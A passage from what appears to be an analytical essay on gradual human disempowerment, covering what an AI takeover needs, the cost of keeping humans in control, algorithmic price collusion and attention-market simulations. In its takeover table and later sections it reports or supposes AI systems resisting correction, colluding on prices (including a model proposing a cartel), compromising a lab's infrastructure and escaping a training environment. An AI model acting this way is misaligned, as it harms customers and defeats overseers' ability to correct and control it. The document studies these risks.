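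But dependence protects the company only while it delivers water. If it stopped, the citizens would lose their reason to defend it and have a strong reason to seize its pumps. This is a problem for accounts in which a system's persistence leads to human extinction. People might tolerate a system that feeds them but ignores their wishes, which would be relative disempowerment, but it is much harder to see why they would protect one that was starving them.

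Citizens might notice the damage too late. For example, a company could supply plenty of water every year by draining an underground reserve, and the citizens might find out only when it was nearly empty. An aligned AI would warn them, but a simple program that only set the price of water wouldn't. Such slow damage can happen without an agent, but only if people overlook it or fail to act for a long time.

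People who profit from a process can plan ways to keep it going. The owner of the water company might give money to friendly politicians, sue the city for breach of contract or move the pumps to another country. No AI has to take part in this resistance. The people resisting also need drinking water, so they would normally stop before everyone died if they understood the danger in time, whereas a misaligned AI might not. But each of them might hope that somebody else would stop first.

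### What a takeover needs

A misaligned AI would have to do several things to take over, and other processes can do some of them too. In the table, "selection alone" means that people still make ordinary decisions but nobody plans to protect the process, whereas self-interested people plan to protect it when it benefits them.

| What a takeover needs | Selection alone | Selection plus self-interested people | A planning AI |
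|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources | Yes, if companies that reinvest more grow faster | Yes, and owners can seek favourable laws | Yes, including things it will need only later |
| Displacing human decisions | Yes, as long as delegation pays | Yes, and managers can drop checks to keep up | Yes, even where delegation doesn't pay at first |
| Surviving correction | Sometimes, if people depend on the process or keep repeating a measure that leaves survivors | Often, through lobbying, lawsuits and evasion | Yes, if it is capable enough, perhaps at the first attempt |
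| Defeating a novel countermeasure | Only by luck | Sometimes, but people have reason to stop if their own lives are at risk | Yes, if it can predict the measure or respond quickly |

The first two rows give little support to the view that humans can lose control only to misaligned agents. Simple tools and ordinary competition could move a great deal of money and many decisions away from most people. Christiano's question still applies to the money, because somebody owns the companies that have it, and owners who can still spend it haven't lost control.

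Planning matters most in the last two rows. To survive one kind of correction, a process may need only to be useful or to have met the same measure before. To survive new measures as people invent them, it needs something that can reason about those people. People are good at inventing new measures, and they can change the rules of a market as well as the companies in it. For example, a government that found automated companies too fast to supervise could tax rapid trading, buy the companies or limit their supply of chips, and a process without foresight would survive each of these only by chance.

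However, a takeover-like outcome doesn't always require defeating a new countermeasure. If people never agree to use one, the last row doesn't apply. The view that misaligned agents are required therefore depends on the prediction that people will notice the danger and act together while they still can. This is plausible for a danger that would kill the leaders of every major country within a few years, but less plausible for a slow loss of influence that leaves everyone well fed, because each year people will have a good reason to delay. How long they delay will depend partly on how much they would have to give up to stay in control.

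## How much it costs a competitor to keep humans in control

A company or country that keeps people in charge may grow more slowly than one that doesn't. The growth or market share it gives up is its competitive penalty, and the argument that competition alone could make humans lose control depends mostly on the size of this penalty. Owners who want a say can accept a tiny penalty, but if it is large, those who accept it will shrink relative to those who don't, until their wishes hardly matter. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive, but they don't estimate its size.

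### The arithmetic of falling behind

Imagine two blocs of countries that start out the same size. One hands its decisions to AI. The other keeps people in charge, and its yearly growth rate is lower by *d*. After *t* years, the slower bloc's size as a fraction of the faster bloc's is

ratio = e^(−*dt*).

This ratio halves every 0.69/*d* years, so the size of *d* makes an enormous difference.

| Growth given up per year | Years until the ratio halves | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 30 years |
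|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 69 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 14 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.002 |

If keeping humans in control slows a bloc's growth by 1 percentage point a year relative to its rival, its people have a lifetime to notice the problem and respond, but if the gap is 20 points, their bloc will be a seventh of its rival's size within ten years.

A penalty of 20% between countries would be very unusual today. If the faster bloc grows by 3% a year, the slower one can't fall behind by more than 3% a year unless it shrinks. A large penalty between countries would therefore require AI to make economies grow much faster than they do now. Companies are more exposed because their customers can quickly switch to a rival, even in an economy that isn't growing.

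The fraction of its growth rate that a bloc gives up, *c*, can be a more useful measure. If two blocs start at the same size, the ratio of the slower bloc's size to the faster's is *G*^(−*c*) once the faster has grown *G*-fold. A bloc that gives up a tenth of its growth will be half its rival's size once the rival has grown a thousandfold, and one that gives up half will be about 3% of its rival's size. Thousandfold growth takes about 230 years at 3% a year, but only about 14 years at 50%.

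Some costs of human control don't compound. A company that pays a team of inspectors might earn 5% less than its rivals every year but still grow as fast as they do, so the gap stays at 5%. The gap widens only if the inspectors use money or time that the company would otherwise have spent on growth.

### What the formula leaves out

The ratio only describes relative size. A bloc that grows by 2% a year doubles its income in 35 years, even if its neighbour grows by 3%. As long as the neighbour respects its property, its people could live very well on a small share of a huge world economy, which would be relative disempowerment at worst. But a small bloc may struggle to defend what it owns. In the discussion of Critch's post, Christiano pointed out that people have typically lost property much faster through war than through differences in saving.

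Redistribution can stop the ratio from falling towards zero. If the faster bloc hands over a fraction τ of its wealth each year, and τ is smaller than *d*, the ratio settles at τ/(*d* − τ). With a penalty of 1%, a transfer of 0.5% a year keeps the two blocs equal. With a penalty of 20%, even a transfer of 1% a year leaves the slower bloc at about a twentieth of the other's size. Governments routinely make such transfers between their own citizens, but no government can force a rival power to make them.

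Regulation can remove the competitive penalty for keeping humans in control, rather than compensate for it. If the law requires every bank to have a person approve large loans, no bank loses business to a domestic rival by doing so. Foreign banks could still undercut them unless their governments agreed to the same rule.

### Paying later

The formula also assumes that the slower bloc gives up some growth throughout the competition. Shulman argued in 2012 that people who care about more than growth could postpone spending on their other goals. He imagined two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to fill the universe with worthwhile lives and one that only wants to spread as fast as possible. He thought the first would be almost exactly as fast as the second, because it could also put nearly all its resources into expansion at first and spend them on good lives later.

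Christiano made the same point with savings. He estimated that if the average saver saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The formula above gives a smaller loss, about a third. By either estimate, someone could spend five times the average fraction of their income and still keep a large part of their original share. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

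Critch agreed that supporting people costs very little in the long run, but disagreed about the early years, when several groups are racing to develop powerful AI. In his example of two rival countries, the business groups gain only small advantages at a time, but he thought these could add up quickly enough in those years to decide who ends up with power.

Shulman's argument is convincing for spending but less convincing for control, because control is harder to postpone. A family can wait to buy a bigger house until its business has grown, but it can't wait that long to find out whether the manager is stealing. The penalty is small if AI systems are like Christiano's aligned chief executive, who can be left alone. If nobody is sure that they are, people have to check on them from the start, when falling behind could hurt them most. Critch's reply is therefore strongest when AI might be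 misaligned.

### How hard markets select

In real markets, a slower competitor often loses ground less quickly than in the table, which always applies the full rate. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant that is more productive than 90% of the others makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant that is more productive than only 10%. Some of this gap is probably measurement error, but much of it lasts for years. If plants can survive alongside rivals that are almost twice as productive, a company could presumably survive the cost of a few human supervisors.

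In an experiment in India, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free management advice to large textile firms near Mumbai, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The firms had survived without basic practices such as tracking their stock. Their owners, fearing theft, also hesitated to give authority to managers from outside the family, so the number of male relatives available to run the mills limited how far a firm could grow. In effect, the owners had been giving up growth to stay in control, and competition hadn't put them out of business. However, tariffs protected them from foreign mills, and local rivals couldn't copy a trustworthy manager the way a company could copy an AI system.

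Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter gave a general explanation for this kind of slack in 1982. They described firms as following routines, which are settled ways of doing things that are rarely reconsidered. A firm looks for a better routine mainly when its profits are disappointing, and it usually looks for one close to what it already does. More profitable firms expand, but building new plants takes years. Imitation is also slow, because much of what makes a routine work is in the heads of the people who carry it out. In their account, profit still sorts firms, as Alchian argued, but much more slowly than his example of travellers choosing a road suggests.

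AI might make it harder for weak firms to survive, because a company can rent the same AI model as its rival within hours but can't easily copy the practices of that rival's best factory. If so, past figures on how long weak firms last could understate how strong competition will be.

Selection can be severe even without AI. Lucia Foster and colleagues found that almost all of the growth in labour productivity in American retail during the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. An industry can therefore change in ten years even if most of its businesses don't, and a shopkeeper who refuses to change may be one of those who close.

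In a later study of manufacturing, Foster and two other economists found that a plant's survival depended more on profit than on efficiency, and that strong demand could keep a less efficient plant going. So customers who prefer a human doctor, or a human to judge their insurance claim, could pay enough extra to cover the cost of keeping humans in control. This only works where customers can tell who is deciding, and patients can't see whether the doctor in the room ever overrules the software.

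### When pricing software competes less

Competition could also weaken as companies hand decisions to software. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple method in which a program tries different actions and keeps a running score of how profitable each one is. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have. They had learned to punish undercutting. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a few rounds, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

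German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provided some early evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins didn't change when only one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in pricing patterns, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with a list of the software's customers. The pattern still fits the simulations well, because a pricing program can't learn to cooperate with a rival program if the other station doesn't use one.

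Language models need much less practice to arrive at high prices. In work first released in 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices against each other, and the agents soon settled well above the competitive level. None of the instructions mentioned collusion, but small changes in their wording affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding price wars. In 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues found that AI sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could talk to each other, and that some models colluded more readily than others.

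More recent models have gone beyond tacit cooperation. In early 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported on a simulation in which AI models ran competing vending machines. Andon Labs instructed the models to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors and proposed an ordinary cartel, in which they would all charge the same prices. The model easily passes the effects test for an agent, since it chose its messages for their effect on the other sellers.

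For customers, this is a small example of an outcome that nobody in charge intended, at least in the simpler cases. But it counts against the argument about competition, because if software keeps margins high, companies are under less pressure and have more money to spend on human oversight. Nothing obliges them to spend it that way, though, and the high prices may depend on the software responding to a rival's price cut at once, without waiting for human approval.

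### What AI companies already delegate

The companies that build AI have gone furthest in handing work to it, so their figures suggest how much a competitor would lose by doing without it. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without any help, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

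A survey in the same report gives a rough idea of how much delegating to agents is worth. In a hypothetical trade, the median of 101 respondents would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, though, and some interviewees complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

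Other measurements are consistent with this. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its own AI research that Claude led grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If it explained all of it, a company that gave up AI assistance would progress about 47% more slowly. By the formula above, that would be a severe penalty, although progress on benchmarks isn't the same as growth in revenue or power.

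But a company can use agents and still keep people in charge of them, so the 47% is closer to a ceiling on the penalty than an estimate of it. The penalty for supervising agents could be much smaller, particularly if people only need to make the larger decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that people still set the company's research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what agents wrote. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

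It is hard to tell whether people are still involved because the company wants them to be or because the agents aren't good enough yet. If the agents' limitations are the reason, human interventions will disappear as the agents improve, and the penalty for insisting on them will rise. One OpenAI researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

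Companies elsewhere seem to be under less pressure so far. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent tool, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Nearly everyone inside OpenAI used it, but adoption outside was lower and more uneven, so many firms were evidently able to hold back, at least for those months.

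### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company was also moving resources into safety work when it announced this in August. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, stopped the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

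So a leading company can stop, at least briefly, without a law or treaty forcing it to. Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days. Even if OpenAI had done nothing during that time while its rivals kept doubling in size every year, it would have fallen less than 5% behind them. After a year of doing nothing, it would have been half their size. The pauses therefore show that the company would accept a small loss, but they are little evidence of whether it would accept a large one.

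The true loss was probably smaller still, because the first pause didn't stop all research. Then, on 7 August, OpenAI limited work on its Astra model, which it suspected of having dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, but the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI commented that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls come in. A company therefore loses little by being cautious about a single model, but such caution may also do little to slow it down overall. The small loss from this kind of pause isn't good evidence that a company could bear the loss from one that did slow it down.

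OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Agents that break into its own systems, or other people's, expose the company to lawsuits and embarrassment, and fixing the problem makes its products better. No single company would have a similar reason to prevent a slow loss of human influence over the economy, since most of the harm would fall on others.

The company's leaders doubt that it could continue this way alone. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

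They also said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and proposed shared limits so that cautious companies wouldn't be left behind. OpenAI has some interest in describing the cost as high, because this makes its caution look more impressive and strengthens the case for restraining its rivals. But it would be odd for OpenAI to ask for limits on itself too if it thought it could pause for as long as it liked without falling behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal didn't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

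## When selection for attention degrades content and when it corrects itself

A company that keeps people in charge may fall behind its rivals, just as a calm writer may lose readers to angrier ones. But readers can also tire of angry posts and look for something better, which gives writers a reason to calm down. Mathematical models and simulations can show when this correction works. They are far too simple to predict what a real platform will do, but they help identify which assumptions lead to trouble.

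### Two ways for posts to get angrier

Angry posts can become more common because readers pass them on more often than calm ones. They can also become more common because people who repeat a calm post tend to add an insult. Only the first of these is selection. George Price, who had been a chemist and a science journalist before turning to evolution, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it in a form that suits posts as well as animals:

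change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

- *z* is the trait of interest. Here it is 1 for an angry post and 0 for a calm one, so its average is the share of posts that are angry.
- *w* is a post's relative fitness, which is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number for all posts.
- Δ*z* is the difference between a post and its copies. If a tenth of a calm post's copies are angry, its Δ*z* is 0.1.
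- E means the average over all the posts in the first round.
- Cov means covariance. It is positive if angry posts tend to leave more copies than calm ones, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if anger makes no difference.

The first term measures selection. The second, which Gardner calls transmission, measures how posts change as people copy them.

If a round starts with 50 calm posts and 50 angry ones, and angry posts again leave 1.2 copies for every copy of a calm post, the next round has 50 calm posts and 60 angry ones. This raises the angry share from 50% to 54.5%. The relative fitnesses are 1/1.1 for calm posts and 1.2/1.1 for angry ones, and their covariance with *z* is 0.045, which matches the 4.5-point increase.

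Now suppose that 10% of the copies of calm posts turn angry. That changes five of the 50 calm copies, so 65 of the 110 posts are angry, or 59.1%. The second term, 0.5 × 0.91 × 0.1, adds another 4.5 points, so in this example rewriting raises the share of angry posts as much as selection does.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the balance between selection and rewriting depends on how many posts are angry at the start. If 1% were, one round of selection would add 0.2 percentage points and one round of rewriting would add almost ten. Selection can only favour posts that already exist, so it works slowly when angry posts are rare. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* points out that people who alter what they pass on don't need any variety to start from.

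Over a longer period, the effects of selection and of changes made in copying can be hard to tell apart. If anger gave posts no advantage, but a tenth of the calm copies turned angry in every round, the angry share would rise from 50% to 83% in ten rounds, close to the 86% it reached with selection alone.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, makes the same point with songs. In each of three simulations, 1,000 singers learn from the previous generation, and the songs get simpler over 20 generations. In the first, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In the second, they choose teachers at random but forget some of the difficult parts. In the third, they prefer teachers with complicated songs but forget so much that the songs get simpler anyway. The three graphs look almost the same, even though selection caused the trend in the first simulation,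 played no part in the second and worked against the trend in the third.

So a feed getting angrier every year doesn't by itself show that selection is responsible. When a maker on the video platform adds a startled face to the next cover, that change belongs in the second term, though the ranking may still be the reason for it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe users, the recommendation algorithm and creators as connected by feedback loops, so a new ranking could affect both terms. A new ranking would have much less effect if the posts were getting angrier because people wrote them with an AI model that tended to use strong language.

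The equation can't predict what will happen next, because it only breaks down a change that has already happened. It also requires a record of which posts came from which. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to online communities, but a platform's records are rarely complete. They may show who reposted a video, but not which videos a creator watched before filming a new one.

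### When a group suffers for what it spreads

An idea can do well inside a community and still hurt the community. The selection term of the Price equation can be split to show both effects:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average of Cov(*w*, *z*) within each group

*W* is the average fitness in a group and *Z* is the group's average trait. The first term on the right measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

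Imagine two online communities that each write 100 posts a month. A harmful idea appears in 20 of the first community's posts and 80 of the second's. In both, posts with the idea are copied 1.2 times as often as posts without it. But the idea drives members away, so the second community writes 10% fewer posts the next month, while the first picks up some of the people who left and writes 10% more.

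| | First community | Second community | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of posts with the idea at the start | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| A month later, if output depends on members | 23% of 110 posts | 83% of 90 posts | 50% |
| A month later, if output doesn't depend on members | 23% of 100 posts | 83% of 100 posts | 53% |

In the second row the idea has gained ground in both communities, yet it is no more common overall. Selection within the communities adds 2.9 points and selection between them removes 3.0. In the third row, AI models keep each community's posts coming at the old rate however many members leave. The community no longer pays for the idea with a smaller output, so the between-group term is zero and the idea spreads. This is the argument about ideas that no longer need human hosts, in numbers. (These are also invented, and chosen so that the two effects nearly cancel.)

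The correction can fail in less dramatic ways. If both communities started with the idea in half of their posts, one community's loss of members would not change the idea's overall share, because *Z* would be the same in both. The correction can also be too slow. If the communities' sizes changed by only 1% in each round of copying instead of 10%, selection between them would remove 0.3 points a round while selection within them still added almost three.

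Gardner notes that when a trait is good for an individual and bad for its group, the equation gives no reason to expect either one's interest to win. Biologists once tended to assume that the group's interest would win in the end, but the outcome depends on how quickly groups fail, how much they differ and how much their failure reduces copying.

### Effort, search and attention

Shrinking can rid a community of bad content, but the process is slow and painful. Readers could get rid of it faster by being selective. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) examines when being selective is worthwhile for them.

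The model has *m* providers, who each make one video per round, and *n* consumers, who each have time for a fraction *σ* of the videos. A provider can make a good video with effort or a poor one without it. Both kinds earn the provider the same amount per view, but a good video is worth *b* more to the consumer. A consumer can watch at random, or spend effort *c* searching for the good videos, watch those first, and fill any remaining time with poor ones.

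Providers and consumers copy whichever choice has been paying better. If *x* is the share of providers who make an effort and *y* the share of consumers who search, they change according to the replicator equations, a standard description of selection in which choices spread in proportion to their advantage:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) × (payoff from effort − payoff from no effort)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*) × (payoff from searching − payoff from watching at random)

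The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) mean that nothing changes when everyone already does the same thing, because there is nobody different to copy.

Searching is most useful when quality is mixed. Suppose there are 20 videos and each viewer watches ten. If four are good, a viewer who searches sees all four and one who doesn't sees two on average, so searching gains two good videos. If ten are good, it gains five. If 18 are good, it gains only one, because a random selection is already nearly as good. The gain can never exceed *mσ*(1 − *σ*) good videos, which is five here. So if

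*mσ*(1 − *σ*)*b* < *c*,

searching never pays. Consumers give it up, effort no longer brings providers any extra views, and they give that up too.

Chujyo and colleagues work through one such case, with 20 providers, 100 consumers who watch half of the videos, a quality gap of 1 and a search cost of 10. The most that anyone can gain by searching is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 5, which is less than the search cost. Effort and searching therefore both disappear, whatever their shares were at the start.

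In another case the quality gap is 3 and searching costs 2. The most anyone can gain is now 15, so searching can pay. If neither group has fallen too low, the market settles where

*x* = 1 − *c*/(*mσb*) = 1 − 2/30,

or about 93% of providers making an effort. Only about 4% of consumers search. This seems too few to keep so many providers honest, but the sums work out. Just under four selective viewers watch ten videos each, and they spread these views over the 18 or 19 good videos. A good video therefore gets about two more views than a poor one, and making an effort costs exactly as much as two views earn.

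The other 96% get nearly the same quality without searching, much as careless shoppers benefit from the few who compare prices. So few searchers are enough only when the effort of making a good video costs little compared with what the video earns. In this example, a good video gets about 50 views, and the effort costs about 4% of what those views earn. If the effort cost as much as 20 views earn, 37% of consumers would have to search.

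The market can also correct itself after a shock. If poor videos become more common, consumers gain more from searching, so more of them do it, and providers have more reason to make an effort. As quality recovers, some consumers stop searching again. The shares of poor videos and of consumers who search swing a few times, by less each time, and then settle.

In a third possible result, every consumer searches but the pay is low for the effort required. Chujyo and colleagues give an example in which 60% of providers make an effort. Here, doubling the pay per view would raise that share to 80%, but further increases would have no effect.

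In the other two cases, pay has little effect on quality. Providers' earnings per view, the cost of their effort and the number of consumers don't affect whether collapse is the only possible result. Poor videos earn as much per view as good ones, so a higher rate doesn't help consumers tell them apart. Doubling the pay in the 93% case would leave quality at 93%, but supporting it would take about half as many selective viewers.

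### A market that can't climb back

Even in the healthy market, collapse is always locally stable, which means that a market close to collapse will fall back into it. A viewer who searches when nobody makes good videos finds none, and a provider who works harder when nobody searches gets no more views, so neither has a reason to go first.

With a quality gap of 3 and a search cost of 2, the tipping point is at about 7% of providers making an effort and 4% of consumers searching. A market that starts below both figures collapses, and one that starts above both recovers to 93%. If a market starts above one figure and below the other, the result depends on how far it is from each.

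Suppose that searching gradually gets harder in the healthy market. As the difficulty rises from 2 to 14, the share of good videos falls from 93% to 53%. At 16, the healthy state no longer exists and the share falls to zero. Lowering the difficulty back to 2 wouldn't be enough to undo this, because the market would already be below the tipping point. People watching the gradual decline might easily overestimate how much time they had.

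Chujyo and colleagues suggest that AI could raise the search cost, *c*, by filling platforms with material that people have to sort through. They rightly call this tentative, because an AI assistant that reliably found the good videos would lower *c* and make collapse less likely. The result depends on which effect is larger, and that can't be determined from the model.

The model also assumes that viewers agree about quality and benefit from it. Chujyo and colleagues mention that people may enjoy sensational or partisan material, or value it as part of who they are. If *b* were zero or negative for most viewers, selective viewing would no longer encourage the content the model counts as good, because selective viewers could be searching carefully for angry posts, for example.

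Another assumption is that consumers who don't search get a random selection, whereas real platforms choose for them, usually with some care. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a single platform that earns money from advertisements and decides who sees what. Viewers scroll through a feed of posts and advertisements and stop when it is no longer worth their time. Viewers who leave see no more advertisements, so the platform has a financial reason to care about quality. It rewards better creators with more exposure, which encourages them to work.

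In this model content differs from what viewers would choose, but it doesn't collapse. The platform sometimes shows people posts that aren't worth their time, because the extra audience encourages a creator to work harder. Creators below a certain level of ability get no audience. If the platform knew exactly how much each viewer valued good content, it would provide what was best for viewers and then take the benefit back through advertising. Because it doesn't know this, creators work less hard than they otherwise would, and some niche subjects may disappear.

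The platform is an agent with respect to content, since it chooses what to show partly to influence what creators make next. It is like a cattle breeder, but it selects for advertising revenue. Selecting for revenue protects viewers only as far as they can judge what is worth their time and leave when it isn't. A viewer who keeps scrolling out of habit and regrets it later would look the same to the platform as a satisfied one.

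### AIs among simulated believers

Low-quality videos waste people's time, but it would be more serious if selection for attention also changed what people believe. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) studies this with a simulation called Digico, which has 20 simulated humans and 10 simulated AIs, modelled loosely on channels on a video site. Each holds a belief between 0 and 9, which can be thought of as a position on a divisive political question, with 0 at one extreme.

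In every step, the channels send messages, also numbered from 0 to 9, and each receives four messages from others. They are more likely to see messages from influential channels and from channels with similar beliefs. They may then change their belief, most easily to one near their current one. After 50 steps, the channels' rules for choosing messages evolve. Rules that attract more views do better, but there is a penalty for sending messages far from the channel's own belief.

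The AIs made up a third of the channels and, with no advantages, got about a third of the views. Bossens and colleagues then let them post more often, evolve faster and start with more influence over the recommendations. With these advantages, they got between 80% and 95% of the views. Their share was highest when influence counted most towards being recommended, and was 60% when it counted least. Posting more often and having more influence made the most difference.

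To study propaganda, Bossens and colleagues fixed all the AIs' beliefs at 0 and counted how many humans came to share that belief. About half did. The share rose to 72% when the humans never changed whom they trusted, and to 85% when they also took their beliefs from only a few channels. In a version where humans gave more weight to successful channels, penalising channels more heavily for sending messages they didn't believe reduced the propaganda's success from 38% to 30%.

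These results are alarming, but they don't show what happens in a world without goals, because somebody had to decide what the AIs would promote. Giving the AIs this fixed belief and no other advantage persuaded 48% of the humans. When the AIs had all the other advantages but not the fixed extreme belief, only 10% of the humans ended up at 0, compared with 5% when the AIs had no advantages. Spreading people evenly over ten beliefs would also put 10% there. In this simulation, then, AIs could win most of the attention through faster posting, faster evolution and better placement, but they drove people to an extreme only when they had a fixed message to promote.

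Even the propaganda was much less effective in a larger population. With 100 AIs and 200 humans, the AIs got a similar share of the views, but beliefs were spread much more evenly because each human could learn from many more channels. Bossens and colleagues present Digico as a way to explore plausible mechanisms, and acknowledge that real people may not change their minds the way the simulated humans do.

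An older experiment comes closer to selection without a goal. In *Bootstrapping of memetic from genetic evolution via inter-agent selection pressures*, Guttenberg and Rosa (2021) let small neural networks exchange short strings of symbols. Networks whose messages caught the others' attention were more likely to reproduce. Some messages soon spread in nearly exact copies, and new ones kept arising, although none of them meant anything.

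Guttenberg and Rosa also had the networks control a walking robot in a simulator. The spreading messages made them neither better nor worse at it, which shows that content can evolve to spread without harming its hosts. But the experiment gave the messages little chance to do harm, because the networks exchanged them only after they had finished walking, and the part of each network that controlled the walking couldn't influence the messages.

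### A platform with almost no algorithm

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested the common belief that ranking algorithms are to blame for the state of social media, which would make it easy to fix. The test used a simulated platform with 500 language-model agents as users. Each agent had a personality based on a real respondent to an American election survey, with an age, an income, a political party and hobbies. In each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

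Three familiar problems appeared:

- Users mostly followed people from their own party. On average only about 8% of the links crossed party lines.
- A few users got most of the attention. The top tenth had 75–80% of all followers, and a tenth of the posts got 90% of the reposts.
- More partisan users got slightly more followers and reposts. The correlations were weak, at 0.11 and 0.09.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but even the basic version of their platform used a simple form of one, a popularity ranking. Half of each user's feed came from accounts the user followed, and the other half came from posts by strangers that had attracted a lot of reposts.

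A better test is the version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order. Attention became much less concentrated. The most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, where 0 means everyone has the same number and a value close to 1 means one person has nearly all. But users still followed their own party just as much, and the link between partisanship and popularity grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg think extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is ordinary.

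The popularity ranking explains much of the inequality in this simulation, but not the other two problems. Users' own choices seem to be enough to cause those, because reposting selects which posts spread even when no software ranks them. When someone reposts a stranger's post, that person's followers see it and some follow the stranger, whose later posts then reach more people. If partisan feeling influences what people repost, it also influences who becomes well known.

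Larooij and Törnberg also tried five other changes to the platform, in more extreme forms than a real company would accept. None of them solved all three problems, and some eased one problem but worsened another. But their users can only post, repost and follow. They can't get bored and leave, whereas in the model by Chen and colleagues, bored users leaving is the main thing that keeps quality up.

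### Can language models stand in for people?

All of this depends on whether language models behave enough like people. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the models are black boxes with biases of their own, and say their findings should be a starting point for further work. In a separate paper, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they reviewed how 35 such studies had checked their simulations. In 22 of them, the only main check was whether the behaviour seemed believable to a person or, in some cases, to another language model.

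Small details can also change the results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Describing the same personality in a different format, such as a table instead of a paragraph, changed how often players cooperated by up to 76 percentage points with one model but only one point with another. In a simulated echo chamber, polarisation depended on how the researchers initially connected the users.

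Echo chambers also seem sensitive to the design of the agents. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reproduced an earlier simulation of them, but the effect weakened when simpler agents replaced the original ones. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), models trained to be helpful and harmless often drift towards agreement when they play social media users, which does not seem typical of real users.

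That last bias makes Larooij and Törnberg's result somewhat more credible, because models that tend to agree should make partisan camps less likely. The camps also appeared with two other language models, and they remained when simulated users couldn't see each other's biographies before deciding whom to follow. However, language models are trained on a great deal of text about how Democrats and Republicans behave online. They may be reproducing those descriptions, in which case the simulation reflects what people have written about social media and doesn't explain why social media is the way it is.

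The best way to address such doubts is to compare simulations with real people, and a few such comparisons exist. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 language-model agents to test three ways of getting people to engage with verified news. One of these, adding more news to the feed, could be compared with a similar study of humans, and the effect went in the same direction. This is encouraging for short experiments of that kind, but it is much weaker evidence for simulations in which thousands of small choices build on one another, because an error in how one user behaves can grow.

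### Who feels the harm, and who can change the rules

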